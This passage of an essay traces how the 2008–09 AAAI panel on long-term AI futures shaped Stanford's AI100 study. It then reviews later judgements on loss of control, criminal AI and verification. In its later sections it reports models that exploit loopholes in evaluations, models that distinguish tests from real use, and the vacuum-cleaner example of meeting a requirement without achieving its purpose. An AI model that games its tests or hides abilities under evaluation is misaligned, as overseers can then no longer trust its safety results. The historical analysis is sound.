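The biggest change concerned loss of control. The interim report had recorded "overall skepticism" and recommended telling outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely. In 2014 Horvitz instead asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what people could do to make them less likely. He distinguished a fast route, the intelligence explosion, from a slow and "insidious" one, so the worry no longer depended on machines rapidly redesigning themselves. He did not mention the panel's scepticism, although it was the panel's most directly relevant conclusion.

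His personal view had probably moved less than this suggests. That December he told The New York Times that warnings about superintelligent machines had not convinced him. In the memo he wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and under the topic of communication he asked whether premature fears might slow or stop valuable research. But the two documents do differ. In 2009 the chairs wanted to explain a conclusion to the public, while in 2014 Horvitz was prepared to let research either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or find ways to prevent them.

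### The people in common

Four of the seven members of the first Standing Committee had been on the 2008–09 panel: Grosz, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell. Five of the 17 members of the first Study Panel had also been on it: Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe. In 2026, AI100's website lists Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another of the 25 members of the 2008–09 panel, as chair of the Standing Committee.

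Four of the 19 people in AAAI's photograph of the Asilomar meeting went on to serve in AI100's first round. So did five of the six panel members missing from the photograph's caption (Etzioni, Grosz, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone). If the caption lists everyone who attended, most of the people who link the two projects were not at the meeting.

The 2009 panel consisted of leading AI researchers, so anyone choosing senior people from the field six years later would probably have picked a few of them again. The shared names are good evidence that Horvitz and Grosz drew on colleagues they knew, but weaker evidence that the panel's deliberations inspired AI100. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, and David McAllester, who had led its group on long-term outcomes, belonged to neither of the new bodies.

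### Did the panel lead to AI100?

Every account that traces AI100 to the panel comes from Horvitz, AI100 or Stanford, and they give somewhat different reasons for creating the study. According to the memo, the panel's questions were too large for one setting. According to the 2016 preface, the idea came from the impact of the Asilomar meeting and advances that were bringing AI into daily life. Grosz and Stone attributed the impetus to "the many positive responses" to the panel. The public response in 2009 had been mixed at best, so they may have meant what colleagues told Horvitz privately.

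Grosz's 2015 slides list a "sense of clear value in repeating this exercise" among the panel's findings, and Horvitz's 2016 slides contain a shorter version. If the members did agree on this in 2009, it would be the most direct link between the two projects. But neither AAAI's interim report nor IJCAI's programme entry for the July 2009 briefing mentions such a finding or a proposal for a longer study. The omission is not conclusive, because the chairs said they were summarising only "several findings", though a recommendation to repeat the study would have taken only one sentence.

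The two sets of slides should count as one source, because they share much of their wording and even a diagram, and Grosz may not have been at Asilomar. They also show signs of later editing. Grosz's list of findings gives deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, as an example of a technical surprise that might cause a jump in capabilities. The interim report does not mention deep learning. Somebody could have raised it at Asilomar, since Andrew Ng was there and was already working on it in 2009, but by 2015 it was the obvious example.

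Something similar may have happened with superintelligence. In her slides, Grosz stressed differences of opinion among AI researchers about disruption and loss of control, as Horvitz later did in his. But she also referred to "rising concerns about risks of superintelligences", which describes 2015 better than 2009.

The main problem with treating the panel as the only cause of AI100 is that Horvitz waited about five years to propose the study. Explaining the motivation for AI100 to The Stanford Daily, he said that "a number of things happened in the past five years". Selman was more specific in his slides from the same period. He wrote that machine perception was finally starting to work, that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, and that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the urgency of the subject. Sebastian Thrun, who had been at Asilomar and later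 led the development of Google's self-driving car, told The New York Times in December 2014 that "A.I. is taking over" and that humans were in charge "less and less".

The panel probably gave Horvitz a working model, many of his topics and some of the people he needed, but progress in the field better explains his timing. Given his long interest in the subject and his means, he might have founded something similar without the panel. The best evidence that it mattered to him is that he began the framing memo with it in 2014, while he was setting up AI100. However, a respectable precedent was also useful when asking a university to make a century-long commitment.

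## How the panel's judgements were revisited (2014 to 2026)

AI researchers later revisited three of the panel's judgements: that radical outcomes were unlikely, that malware able to learn was a coming danger, and that complex systems needed verification. Bart Selman was one of the first to do so, in slides from about five years after Asilomar. The slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

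Selman thought machine perception was the main reason that many researchers had changed their minds. For more than fifty years, he said, they had developed methods of reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that the system would get information about its surroundings from elsewhere. Robots couldn't really see or hear. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once perception began to work, researchers could connect it to the older methods, which made many of them useful at the same time.

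This is a good reason to expect more capable robots, but a weaker reason to expect an intelligence explosion, because being able to see doesn't make a machine better at designing machines. Selman himself listed large gaps, including common sense. A reader needs common sense to work out what "it" refers to when told that a ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam. Language models now handle such sentences routinely.

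In an aside, Selman also admitted that researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had moved on to other methods. This weakens the panel's main reason for calm. The disappointing progress that the chairs had described in 2009 was partly due to inadequate hardware, which was improving every year. Nobody could have known which methods would benefit, but it was reasonable to expect progress to speed up at some point.

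Selman saw no agreement on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically, but AI researchers would find it very hard to restrict existing technology such as face recognition. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI modules that would "watch" over a running system.

### The research-priorities paper

The panel also had some influence outside AI100. In 2015 researchers circulated an agenda for AI safety research, drafted with input from people at a conference that January, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), calls the work a natural continuation of efforts that included the 2008–09 panel. None of the three had been a member. The citation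 is modest evidence of influence, because they might well have written the same agenda if the panel had never met.

Russell and colleagues did take one of the panel's recommendations much further. The panel had asked for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and they explained why verification would not be enough. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". The assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be wrong. For example, if an engineer requires a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, instead of requiring a clean floor, the robot can meet the requirement by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

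Learning makes a system harder to check, because the designer no longer writes all of its behaviour. Statistical theory offers some guarantees for learning systems, but mostly in unrealistically simple settings, and even there they require enormous amounts of data. Self-improving machines raise a further difficulty. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't, in the obvious way, prove that another system much like itself is reliable, so a self-improving machine would have trouble proving that its successor was safe to switch on.

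The paper also suggested a different response to unlikely dangers. Russell and colleagues wrote that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks was negligible. They argued that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify a modest amount of research, just as it justifies insuring a house against fire. The panel's scepticism is compatible with this argument, since most people who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire.

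A weakness of this argument is that "non-negligible", like the panel's "low likelihood", has no number attached, so many remote dangers might qualify. The paper warned against confident dismissal by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. But this is one famous failure, and the paper did not count the times scientists dismissed an idea and were right. The insurance argument is strongest where the research is cheap and would be useful anyway, as is true of much work on verification.

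### Radical outcomes

In its 2016 report, AI100's first Study Panel was more dismissive than the AAAI panel had been. It found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind", and said a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon or "probably even possible". The statement about an imminent threat was sound in 2016, but the one about possibility needs a different kind of argument, because the limits of existing machines are poor evidence about what people could ever build.

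The Study Panel's description of those limits was accurate at the time. The panel knew of no general-purpose AI, and each application took years of specialised research. But the report was meant to look ahead to 2030, and this description became outdated in less than half that time. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford computer scientist who chaired the 2026 Study Panel, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

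The 2016 panel also thought that machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" were unlikely in the near future. This prediction is harder to assess. Developers have made agents that carry out longer tasks with less human oversight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records, but people still give most of these agents their goals. Whether an agent that works alone for a day on an assigned task has a long-term goal depends on how the term is defined.

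In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), AI100's second Study Panel described its view as an "insider's" perspective and emphasised AI that people were already using. The World Economic Forum (2021) summarised the message as AI leaving the laboratory, with its promises and perils becoming real. ActuIA reported that the panel stressed the danger of "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI is a cure-all when it is only a tool. The 2009 panel had likewise thought that outsiders expected too much of AI. Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, praised the 2021 report for avoiding sensationalism but thought it might underestimate AI's economic impact.

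The 2021 report's larger omission became obvious when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the report. Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel, said in an hpd interview, *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026), that the report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had missed the ChatGPT moment.

AAAI returned to the format of the 2008–09 panel in 2025 with a Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. At least seven members of the earlier panel took part, including Horvitz and Selman. Russell and Wooldridge also took part. AAAI (2025) supplemented the members' opinions with a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A similar share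 prioritised an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general intelligence directly.

The survey improved on 2009, when readers could not tell how many panelists shared the "overall skepticism". But it asked about only one route to general intelligence, and a respondent could doubt that route while expecting researchers to find another soon. So the question of timing, which AAAI had put first in its 2008 charge, again went mostly unanswered.

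By November 2026 AI100's tone had changed. The tenth of the Study Panel's twelve main findings in *AI Goes Mainstream*, AI100's third report, was that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). In 2009 the chairs had used science fiction as their example of a catastrophic view that the public needed help to put in perspective. The finding clearly departs from the 2009 advice to reassure people. It departs less clearly from the judgement that radical outcomes were unlikely, because the Study Panel didn't name the risks in the finding or say how likely they are, and an emerging risk may still be small.

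Other evidence from 2026 supports a middle position on loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by AI Governance Tracker, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. For example, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss a dangerous ability before release.

The most direct evidence on the intelligence explosion is how far AI now contributes to its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate synthetic training data. This does not amount to the explosion I. J. Good described, which requires the rate of improvement to rise steeply. AI may do much of the work behind each improvement while the rate stays the same, because the remaining problems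 are harder. Still, part of Good's loop now exists, since machines help to design better machines. No machine could do useful work of that kind in 2009.

The 2009 panel's judgement has held up in a narrow sense, because there has been no intelligence explosion or large-scale loss of control in the seventeen years since. Someone who said in 2009 that both were unlikely by 2026 had good reasons and was right. But the panel gave no date, and its members could not reasonably infer from the field's slow progress that scientists would stay comfortable. By Selman's account, many had stopped being comfortable within about five years.

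### Criminal AI

The panel's warning about malware has held up better. By 2015 the idea was no longer unusual, and Russell and colleagues thought it probable that attackers would use AI. They also expected defenders to use it, for instance to detect intrusions or search code for weaknesses. The same search can also help an attacker who finds a weakness first.

In 2026 AI100's Study Panel called cybersecurity "a major area of risk for the abuse of AI" and added that powerful AI systems might themselves cause real-world harm in this area. This second possibility widens the 2009 panel's warning, which was about criminals and hostile governments using AI as a tool. As Constantin reported, the 2026 panel also noted that AI systems had found serious security flaws in code.

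Finding flaws in code is a different ability from patiently studying a victim, which is what the 2009 panel imagined. But both are useful to criminals, which supports the panel's advice to start work on defences early. Companies can take years to replace old software, so a defender who waited for the first serious attacks would probably start too late.

### Verification

Verification has become a standard part of safety research. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities for AI safety, has separate sections on defining a system's purpose, building the system, checking that it works as specified and assessing the risk of losing control. In 2009 the panel strongly supported research on verification but was sceptical about the danger of losing control, which is now one of the main reasons for doing that research.

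Progress has been slower than the broad support might suggest. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) argued that researchers urgently need better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI. Measurement is a more modest aim than proof, because a test shows only how a model behaved in the cases tried. The 2009 panel had hoped to understand the whole range of a system's behaviour.

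Even the tests have become less dependable. According to AI Governance Tracker, some models find loopholes in evaluations, much as the vacuum cleaner meets its requirement without leaving the floor clean. A good score is then weak evidence that a model behaves well. A proof would not remove the difficulty, because an engineer would still have to state formally what the model ought to do. Current techniques make failures less common in agents that work on their own, but still too common for high-stakes uses.

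### Whether five years is too long

"This report will be out of date by the time you read it," AI100's third Study Panel wrote. According to Smith, the members also observed that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026, and they expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continued. Faster research may make such reports go out of date sooner. AI is shortening some scientific projects from years to months or weeks, according to idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), a German press release about the report.

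There is still a case for a slow cycle. AI100 returns to its standing questions every five years, and the 2026 panel compared its answers to twelve of them with those from 2021. This lets readers see which worries lasted and which faded much more easily than they could from news reports. Five years also gives a panel time to notice changes that are too gradual to show up from one year to the next.

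A faster cycle would not necessarily have produced better forecasts. An annual report written in September 2022 might have missed ChatGPT just as the 2021 report did, but AI100 could then have corrected itself in 2023. Instead, governments and companies made many of their first decisions about general-purpose AI while the latest AI100 report predated ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report* has come out more often, with editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

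AI100 helped fill this gap by starting the annual AI Index. The second edition already recorded a growing focus on language, the area that later produced ChatGPT, according to Lab Manager's *Survey of AI Trends Finds Advances in Working with Human Languages*. The ninth and latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that people had adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet.

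The Index can't replace the longer reports, however, because it is best at tracking what people already know how to count. The editors wrote that what they cannot yet measure "matters just as much as what we can". Adoption is fairly easy to count, but the probability that people will lose control of an AI system is not, and assessing it still depends on a panel's judgement.
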